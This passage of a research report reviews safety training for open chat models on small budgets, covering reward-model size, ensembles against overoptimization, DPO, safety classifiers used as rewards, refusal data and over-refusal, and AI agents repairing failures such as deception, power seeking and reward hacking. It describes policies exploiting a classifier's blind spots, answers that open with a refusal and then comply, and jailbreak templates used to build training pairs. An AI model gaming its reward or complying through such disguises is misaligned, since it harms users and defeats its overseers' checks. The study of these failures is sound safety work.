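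Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of four brought the smaller model to 53.0%, recovering more than half of the difference. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preferences. They also found that larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

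*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. The larger one was much better at picking the best of 16 answers. Its picks scored an average of 10.3 points above the starting model, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Yet when the researchers used each to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the policy's overall average was 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller. Most of that difference came from school mathematics, where accuracy was 58% with the larger reward model and 53% with the smaller.

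The safety score, which combines a test for toxic text with XSTest, barely changed. It was 91.8 before PPO, 91.8 after training with the smaller reward model and 91.9 with the larger. This doesn't show that a small reward model is good enough for safety training. UltraFeedback's labels carry almost no information about safety, so a larger model had little more to learn from them, and the starting model already scored well. Hou and colleagues ran no safety test. A proper experiment would train reward models of different sizes on comparisons about harm, then measure how often the resulting policies give unsafe answers and how often they refuse harmless requests.

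Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at a time. The company trained one teacher model for skills and another for safety, then distilled both into the final model. In early versions, it compared safety teachers of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, using the same data and training recipe. The larger teacher cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused or redirected also fell by 3.1%.

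A teacher differs from a reward model because it shows the student which words to produce, while a reward model only scores what the policy has written. Beam's safety teacher had gone through reinforcement learning with rewards from a separate judge, but the comparison did not vary that judge's size. The result still suggests that small models have trouble telling a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful. A small reward model has to make the same distinction, so it may have the same trouble, but nobody has shown this directly. The figures also come from a preliminary version of the company's own test.

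### Several small reward models instead of one large one

A team that can't afford a larger reward model can train several small ones and trust a high score only when their scores agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models in a setup like Gao's. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

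They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 6.0, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer probably exploits a flaw in the fifth model. The averages are 2.84 and 2.5, so averaging still favors the first answer. The lowest scores are 1.9 and 2.5, and the penalized scores, with a constant of 0.5, are about 1.6 and 2.5, so both of these methods favor the second answer.

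The experiment confirmed this. In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Among the ensemble methods, only averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In PPO, the other two methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final score.

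Five models of 44 million parameters are together still far smaller than one of 1.3 billion, and fine-tuning copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a bigger one. But all five start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same pairs, so they can share a mistake, and an answer they all overrate gets a high score under every rule for combining their scores. If the labels rank a polite scam message above a refusal, all five reward models will learn to do the same.

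Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers is another remedy, but small teams usually drop it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with small models and a gold model as the labeler. Overoptimization decreased each round but never quite disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Each round used only 1,000 prompts, so with AI labels the extra comparisons would cost very little.

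### From the reward model to DPO

DPO goes further and removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that under certain assumptions a team can reach the goal of reinforcement learning by training on the pairs directly. Their argument starts from the quantity that PPO maximizes, which is the average over the policy's own answers of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

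As before, π is the policy, π₀ is the fixed earlier model, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

The first step is to write down the policy that maximizes this quantity:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

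To see why no policy can do better, solve that equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Putting this into the original quantity gives

β · log Z(x) − β · log( π(y | x) / π\*(y | x) )

The policy does not affect the first term. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, subtracts β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = π\*.

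This does not yet help in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute. But the reward-model formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels out.

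The last step is to put the trainable policy π in place of π\* and make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer a and rejected answer b, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β · log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss, except that an answer's reward is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

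At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that gives two answers equal scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer twice as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is then 20 times larger, the implied probability of the observed choice is 57%, and the loss falls to 0.55. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

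DPO is popular with small teams because it keeps two models in memory where PPO keeps four, and it generates no text during training. The two methods share a goal only in theory, because the derivation of that shared goal assumes that people's choices follow the reward-model formula, and a finite set of preference pairs leaves most possible answers without a comparison.

### What disappears along with the reward model

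A team using PPO can check its reward model before training the policy on it. The team can score a few hundred answers that people have already marked as harmful or harmless, as Anthropic did, and fix the data if the scores are wrong. It can also let a safety score override the helpfulness score, as Meta did.

With DPO, the reward model exists only inside the policy. Anyone who keeps a copy of the earlier model can compute the reward for any answer from the two models' probabilities, and the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". But this score becomes available only as the policy trains, so by the time a team can find a mistake in it, the policy has already learned the mistake. DPO also never scores new answers during training, so there is no step at which a safety score could override another score.

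DPO also drops fresh sampling. It trains on answers collected earlier, whereas PPO scores answers generated by the current policy. This matters because the DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. In the example above, the chosen answer became twice as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. If the chosen answer had instead become half as probable and the rejected one a fortieth as probable, the ratio would still have changed by a factor of 20, and the loss would be the same.

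In that second case, both answers have lost probability, which must go to answers outside the pair. PPO would sample some of those answers and penalize any that the reward model recognized as harmful, but DPO cannot do this.

Rafailov and colleagues recommended running DPO on preference pairs written by the SFT model it starts from. If a team has only someone else's pairs, they suggested first doing SFT on the chosen answers to bring the model closer to the data. With Anthropic's HH dataset, that means training on many harmful answers. In the experiments in *More is Less*, models became safest by learning from their own answers, which also supports using fresh samples. A team can get fresh samples without PPO by having its current policy write new pairs and running DPO again, but it needs something to label those pairs.

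### Does DPO make models less safe?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which wrote positive film reviews, summarized forum posts and answered single questions. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The questions came from the HH dataset, and GPT-4 judged how helpful the answers were, but nobody measured harm. The researchers left DPO's behavior on unfamiliar kinds of prompt for further study.

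The most direct comparison is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five datasets, using the same labeled pairs for both. The starting model scored 91.8 on safety.

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 92.0 | 92.6 |
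| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | AI model | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO was on average 2.3 points safer than DPO, but its whole lead comes from the Chatbot Arena dataset. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The choice of data affected safety far more than the choice of method. In a wider comparison using only DPO, the safety score ranged from 58.1 with a later Chatbot Arena dataset to 93.1 with HH or Nectar. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

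PPO's safety fell about half as much as DPO's on the Chatbot Arena data. That might mean PPO is less affected by labels that reward harmful answers, but one dataset is weak evidence. Ivison and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which PPO did better than DPO on safety and programming, and DPO did poorly when the preference pairs were unlike the starting model's own answers.

DPO on safety pairs sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests in Tang and Yen's distilled models, but the unsafe rate of Ai2's OLMo 3 rose after its DPO stage. DPO can have either effect because its loss reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may or may not be safety.

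Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO often overfits preference pairs made for safety training, so a model learns to handle requests like those in the training set but fails on others. They measured how much seeing the prompt reduces a model's uncertainty when it predicts each answer. In many pairs, the reduction was much larger for one answer than for the other. They then split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into a half with small differences and a half with large ones, and ran DPO on each.

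The half with large differences looked better during training, because the model separated chosen from rejected answers by a wider margin, but the resulting models were slightly less safe. A Mistral model trained on the other half scored 1.28% better on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, and 4% better on XSTest. These differences are small, but like the results in *More is Less*, they suggest that a DPO run that fits its training pairs easily may have learned something other than safety.

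Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted the loss to give less weight to whichever answer the model already predicts more easily from the prompt. They report an 8.01% improvement on StrongREJECT for a Qwen model. The change needs no new labels or reward model, so a small team could try it at little cost.

### Borrowing a safety classifier

A team that wants a separate scorer but can't train one can use an existing classifier built to detect harmful text. Companies and research groups release such classifiers mainly for filtering chatbots' input and output. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested one as the reward in reinforcement learning. Jev is a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text, which makes it cheap to run.

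For each answer to a harmful prompt, the reward was one minus the probability that the answer helps cause harm. For harmless and borderline prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer is a refusal. A second version added a helpfulness score, also from Jev, for the harmless and borderline prompts. The training prompts were 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% harmless.

The researchers trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose developers had already given them some safety training. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely. GRPO also does without PPO's value model. A run took about six hours on one H200 processor. Jev's fees were $1.60 to $2.20 per run for the version without the helpfulness score.

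The researchers ran each version twice with different random seeds, and the table gives both results. The borderline prompts are harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. The win rates are based on another language model's judgments.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success rate | Refusals of borderline prompts | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | |
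| Llama, harm and refusal | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 23%, 34% |
| Llama, with helpfulness added | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59%, 53% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | |
| Qwen, harm and refusal | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 17%, 20% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness added | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44%, 47% |

With the helpfulness score, Llama's attack success rate fell from 28.7% to 3.3% or less, and its answers beat the original model's more than half the time. One of the two Llama runs also refused fewer borderline prompts than the original model, so its safety did not come from refusing everything that sounds dangerous. The Qwen runs are less encouraging, because the safest of them refused 70% of the borderline prompts, almost four times the original model's rate.

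Results also varied within a single run. One Llama run without the helpfulness score had an attack success rate of 1.3% after 200 training steps and 15.3% after 300. This is a reason to test several saved versions of a model instead of assuming that the last is the best.

### What the classifier lets through

Because Jev is separate from the policy, Lee and colleagues could check it before training. Of 267 answers that people had already labeled harmful, Jev classified 30 (11.2%) as safe with high confidence. It never confidently classified a safe answer as harmful. This one-sided error is a risk in a reward because a policy can raise its score by producing the kind of harmful answers that the classifier misses.

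A second classifier would catch only some of these. When the researchers set two open classifiers to be equally selective, Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 10.9% of the harmful answers and WildGuard 12.4%. Each missed about half of the 30 answers that Jev missed. If Llama Guard's errors were unrelated to Jev's, it would have missed about three. A team that trains with one classifier and tests with another may therefore miss much of the remaining harm.

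The researchers tested whether training leads the policy to exploit this weak spot. They used Qwen3Guard, a classifier that played no part in the reward, to find harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Such answers became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. In one Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training reduced the harm that Jev could not detect more slowly than the harm it could.

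Small changes to the reward gave worse results. When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to yes or no, the rate of harmful answers that Jev passed with confidence rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. A likely contributor is that all eight answers to a harmful prompt then got the same reward 92% of the time, and in those cases the algorithm had nothing to learn from. HarmBench alone would not have revealed the problem, because its attack success rate still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

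Replacing Jev with WildGuard as the reward also seemed to work on HarmBench, where the attack success rate fell to 4.0% and 6.3%. But the harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed roughly doubled in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts, according to a second outside judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

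Automatic judges can also flag too many answers as harmful. Two people read 200 answers from late in two of the Llama runs, including 60 that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60. Across the whole sample, ten answers that Jev had confidently passed were finally labelled harmful, and the strongest commercial models the researchers tried caught only one of them. But none of the ten was judged harmful by both readers, so many of the harmful answers that classifiers miss may be ones that people are also unsure about.

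A team that borrows a classifier also depends on its owner, who may replace it at any time. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues repeated their checks, scoring 4,324 labeled answers for $0.14. The new version passed 29 of the 267 harmful answers with high confidence, almost the same number as before. A small team can easily afford that check, and two people can read 200 answers from the team's own model in about a day.

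## 2024 to 2026: adding safety data back, or choosing not to

The most direct way to teach a model to refuse is to put good refusals in its SFT data. The first cheap chatbots were trained on few such examples, and in 2023 there was no open SFT dataset for teaching refusal. Researchers soon measured how many examples a model needs. By late 2024 some open teams routinely included safety data, while other developers deliberately left it out.

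### How few examples it takes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built a safety dataset from 2,000 questions that Anthropic's red-teamers had asked. GPT-3.5-turbo reworded each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and wrote a safe answer to each, usually a refusal. The researchers considered using the answers in HH but found too few reasonable refusals.

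Three pretrained models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, were fine-tuned with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus zero to 2,000 safety examples. Each run used two ordinary workstation processors.

With no safety examples in its training data, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. They compared versions trained with different numbers of safety examples using OpenAI's moderation service and a scoring model trained on human ratings of harm. By both measures, harm started to fall with just 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training data.

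Adding safety data left the models about as helpful as before. On a sample of AlpacaEval prompts, LLaMA 7B won 30% of comparisons without safety data, 34% with 500 safety examples and 33% with 2,000. These differences are small enough to be chance. At Alpaca's price of about a cent per example, 1,000 safety examples would cost about $10.

Using more safety examples also made the model overcautious. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B responded this way to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts paired with normal answers. AlpacaEval did not reveal the problem, presumably because few everyday requests sound dangerous.

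The wording of the training examples and test prompts also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded versions. In testing, even the model with no safety data tended to disagree when asked whether it held some hateful opinion, but it would write an argument for that opinion when told to. A team that tests its model only with questions could therefore overestimate its safety.

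A few hundred safety examples are enough to stop a model from complying with most blunt harmful requests. But Bianchi and colleagues did not test disguised requests, and they expected skilled attackers to get around the training.

### Why the effect can fade

Many small teams start from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that even ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken such a model's safety. The distillation experiments with harmless data written by Databricks staff later showed the same effect. The usual remedy is to add safety examples, but the model can also lose what it learns from them.

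Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, blame the uniformity of refusals for how easily later training removes them. When they gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmful requests, half of its replies began "I cannot provide information". For harmless requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies. They suspected that a model learns a stock refusal as a habit with little connection to the meaning of the request, which makes it easy to overwrite.

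To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and, separately, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Both targets also pushed on the model's output layer about eight times as hard as safe answers written for each request.

The researchers then took pretrained models and trained them on safety data before ordinary fine-tuning. The safety data had three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, the dataset's original answers, and new answers explaining why each request was harmful. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that scored 3 or more on a five-point scale of harm.

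| Model and source of safety prompts | Type of safe answer | After safety training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Do Not Answer | Fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Original answers | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SORRY-Bench | Fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Original answers | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |

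Explanations gave the best results at both points, and a third pairing of model and dataset showed the same order. A small team can get these explanations by asking an existing chat model to analyze why a request is harmful, so they cost no more than stock refusals. But as the last column shows, even the best versions gave harmful answers to well over half of the requests after ordinary training.

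In these experiments, the safety data came before the ordinary data, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mixed the two in a single run and did no further training. A team that plans several rounds of fine-tuning would therefore be wise to include safety examples in every round, or at least in the last, and to repeat its safety tests after each round.

### How Ai2 put the step back

Ai2 used far more safety data than a few hundred examples. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, list 939,344 prompts for SFT, of which 110,983, or about 12%, are for safety and related refusals. They come from three datasets that Ai2 researchers had helped to create:

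- CoCoNot covers requests that a model should not simply go along with. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, impossible to answer or based on the idea that the model is human. It also has contrasting prompts that the model should answer.
- WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, both plain and disguised, along with harmless ones that resemble them.
- WildGuardMix also combines harmful and harmless prompts. Its original answers came from a weaker model, so the team had GPT-4o write new ones.

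Ai2 had already tried WildJailbreak on an older model, Tülu 2 7B, whose other training data contained no refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that the trained model complied with 1.7% of disguised harmful requests and refused 1.6% of disguised harmless ones. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so these rates look better than they would on unfamiliar attacks.

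For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety data. Its average score over six safety tests was 93.1 with the data and 74.7 without. Without the data, the model did slightly better on two mathematics tests and slightly worse on programming and following instructions, and its average over the 11 non-safety tests was about half a point lower. The safety data therefore did not measurably reduce the model's overall performance on other tasks, much as Meta had found with Llama 2-Chat.

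The score of 74.7 is surprisingly high for a model trained without dedicated safety data. It almost matches the 75.2 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Tülu's other training data included many answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the model may have learned to refuse from them, as Vicuna probably had from ChatGPT.

Four of the six tests were HarmBench, XSTest and two collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training. The other two came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the sources of most of the safety training data. Ai2 removed training prompts that shared long runs of words with the tests, about 1% of each dataset, but the remaining prompts still resemble the test prompts in style. Ai2 also used its own WildGuard classifier to decide which answers counted as refusals. For other skills, but not for safety, the team kept a second set of tests that it did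 not look at during development. The 18-point gain may therefore be somewhat inflated. Still, the final 8-billion-parameter model refused 94.7% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 82.8% for Meta's chat model, so the training also worked beyond Ai2's own datasets.

Later stages undid part of the gain. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO, and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and precise instructions. On the Do Anything Now set of jailbreaks, it fell from 88.3 to 62.0. The overall safety score dropped during DPO even though about 15% of the prompts available for that stage came from the safety datasets, so including safety prompts in a stage does not guarantee that the model will remain as safe. The score on XSTest, which also counts needless refusals, rose from 90.4 to 93.3, so some of the lost refusals may have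 been unnecessary.

The pattern recurred in OLMo 3, a later Ai2 family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the unsafe rate of its 7-billion-parameter chat model was 39.0% before any chat training, fell to 3.0% after SFT, and then rose after DPO.

### Preference pairs that punish needless refusals

Preference training can reduce harmful answers further, but it can also make a model refuse too much. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, used supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca's data to train pretrained models from eight open families, then trained them on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones and gave worse ordinary answers.

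A variant called SafeDPO had the same side effects. It uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. This would fix the main defect in HH if someone had labeled the answers, but it does not stop a model from learning to refuse too readily.

Cherednichenko and Klypa think part of the problem is that DPO lets the chosen answer lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Their method, Suan, replaces the DPO loss with

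loss = −log σ( log π(a | x) − log π(b | x) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) )

where a is the chosen answer, b is the rejected one, τ sets the strength of the preference, and the sum covers both answers. The second part is zero when an answer has the same probability as before training, and it grows as the probability moves in either direction.

In the earlier example of two outcomes with the same DPO loss, Suan's sum is 0.61 when the chosen answer gains probability and 1.23 when both answers lose probability, so training favors the first outcome.

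Cherednichenko and Klypa report that Suan was nearly as safe as DPO, with fewer needless refusals and better answers. They tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with default settings from earlier papers, which gave Suan an advantage. Suan needs no extra data or reward model, so a small team could easily compare it with DPO on its own pairs.

Another solution is to change the pairs. An appendix to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the company built safety pairs for an open model. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. To get harmful answers, the team wrapped prompts in jailbreak templates, or asked a model directly and used a safety classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For a harmless prompt, the chosen answer is a normal reply that the classifier considers safe, and the rejected one is a refusal from a model instructed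 to refuse. Five open models wrote the answers, and the team randomly picked one suitable pair per prompt.

If every pair had a harmful prompt, a reward model could do well by giving high scores to anything that sounds like a refusal. That rule fails on pairs with harmless prompts, so when they are included, the reward model's scores have to depend on what the user asked for.

NVIDIA used the pairs, together with human preference data, to train a reward model with 235 billion parameters. A small team could not afford that model, but it could build similar pairs with open models and an existing classifier, then use them for DPO. The templates may leave stylistic traces in the pairs. *More is Less* showed that DPO easily picks up on such differences, so the team would need to test the result on harmful and harmless prompts written in other ways.

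### Is it a matter of money?

The teams that documented this work most fully were well funded. Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million by Interconnects' estimate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its main 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took all but about nine of those days. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens, which would far exceed any budget this report calls small.

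But the safety data accounted for very little of this. The final SFT run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 used 32 processors for six hours, or about $380 at the same price. If the safety examples were of average length, their 12% share cost about $45. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about $750 out of $6,400. Other teams can also download the data from Ai2 for free.

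The remaining difficulty is deciding how much safety data to include. Too little leaves a model willing to comply with harmful requests, and too much makes it overcautious, so a team has to train several versions and test each for both faults, which takes time and some skill. Still, a team that can afford to fine-tune a chatbot can afford a basic version of this step.

Priorities explain these choices more than cost does. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 report, recalls working at Hugging Face, which released Zephyr. The team there tried to collect preference data like OpenAI's and Anthropic's and share it with other researchers. It had little control over the labelers' pay and conditions, so it paid extra to have only US workers. Lambert writes that the labelers' treatment was not the team's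 main topic of discussion because the need for an open version of ChatGPT seemed so great.

Some of the team's difficulties did involve money. Vendors resisted letting Hugging Face publish the data it had bought, and negotiations took many hours. Lambert thinks preparing the data in-house would have helped, but the team probably lacked the money and time.

The team's test releases could produce harmful text, so it added a warning to the interface. It was willing to hold back a model that was not capable enough, but it never thought as hard about holding one back for safety. Lambert concludes that "we still prioritize capabilities over safety", even at a company known for its interest in ethics, and suggests that this reflected what open-source developers wanted.

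This is one person's account, but it fits what happened with Zephyr, whose benchmark score rose when the team filtered out refusals and disclaimers. Benchmarks that reward only helpfulness give teams a reason to leave out safety data even when it is free.

A larger budget doesn't guarantee attention to safety either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model whose internal design differs from OLMo 3's. Its developers compared the two models on knowledge and reasoning after chat training, but list as a limitation that they had not considered what the new design meant for safety.

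### The case for leaving refusals out

Some developers regard refusals as a defect. Eric Hartford, who retrained open chatbots on data with the refusals removed, argued in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that people differ in their culture and politics, so no single company's idea of acceptable answers should bind everyone. He also argued that built-in refusals obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a convincing villain, and that people who run a model on their own computers should be able to decide what it does.

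Hartford's essay proposed starting with a model that follows instructions and then adding whatever restrictions suit the application. The developers of a children's tutor and a tool for investigating crimes could then each set the rules they need, without having to fight rules that somebody else trained into the model. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, similarly wants the model to follow the instructions of whoever deploys it and thinks safeguards belong in the surrounding system.

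Good evidence supports parts of this argument. Crude safety data does impose other people's mistakes on users. For example, models trained on HH refused harmless prompts about some groups far more often than others. A filter in an application is also easier to inspect, adjust and replace than behavior spread across billions of parameters. Refusals trained into a downloadable model can't stop a determined person, since fine-tuning removes them cheaply and sometimes by accident.

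Hermes 3 gives some idea of what the policy means in practice. Like Tülu 3, it started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, and Lambert and colleagues tested both models. The table shows how often each 70-billion-parameter model responded correctly, by refusing harmful requests and, on XSTest, also by answering harmless ones.

| Test | Hermes 3 70B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 54.7% | 97.8% |
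| WildGuardTest | 66.6% | 98.9% |
| Do Anything Now jailbreaks | 26.7% | 67.7% |
| XSTest | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Average of all six tests | 57.9% | 88.3% |

Hermes still refuses many unsafe requests. It scored 89.3% on XSTest, so it must have refused at least three-quarters of the unsafe prompts, even if it answered every harmless one. It did much worse when requests were disguised.

Hermes's lower safety scores did not come with any obvious gain in ability. At 405 billion parameters, Hermes averaged 65.8 on safety and 74.4 on the other tests, while Tülu averaged 86.7 and 80.0. The two models differ in all their training data, so the gap on the other tests can't be attributed to the safety data, but that data evidently did not prevent Tülu from scoring higher. Cost is also unlikely to explain Hermes's lower safety scores, because fine-tuning a model of that size takes hundreds of processors,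 and adding some refusals to the training data would cost little by comparison.

The main objection to leaving safety to the application is that people may run the model without one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model at home is both its operator and its user, so there is no filter unless they install one. The moderation filters in Alpaca's and Vicuna's public demos covered only the demos, and the warning in Hugging Face's interface reached only people who used that interface. Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of every copy of the model until someone removes them.

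How much this matters depends on who would misuse the model. Trained refusals do little against a skilled person who is willing to retrain it. They do more against people who act on impulse or don't know how to change a model, and they protect users who never meant any harm, like the LIMA user with the noisy neighbor if that complaint had been real. Bianchi and colleagues likewise said that their method makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

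User control does not require an unsafe default, either. Ai2 publishes OLMo 3's pretrained model, its training data and the versions from each intermediate stage, so a novelist or a crime researcher can start from an earlier version or retrain without the safety data. A developer who agrees with Hartford about control could do the same, and people who want a model without refusals could choose one knowingly. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns only the default, where the case for including safety data is stronger because the data is cheap and does little harm to the model's performance.

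### Repair by AI agents

By 2026, a team could hand much of the work of fixing a model to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods for small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship program. The three chose ten failures for the agents to address: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

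For each failure, some agents first reviewed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each wrote a short description of a method before trying it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the result with the others. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They could not train on answers from a stronger model, so most methods used the small model's own outputs. For jailbreaks, the agents typically combined safety fine-tuning with direct changes to the internal activity that controls refusal.

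The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. This stopped an agent from succeeding by improving on a single test. When they used only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

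With several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always helped in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure.

Many small teams could afford this. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, plus processor rental.

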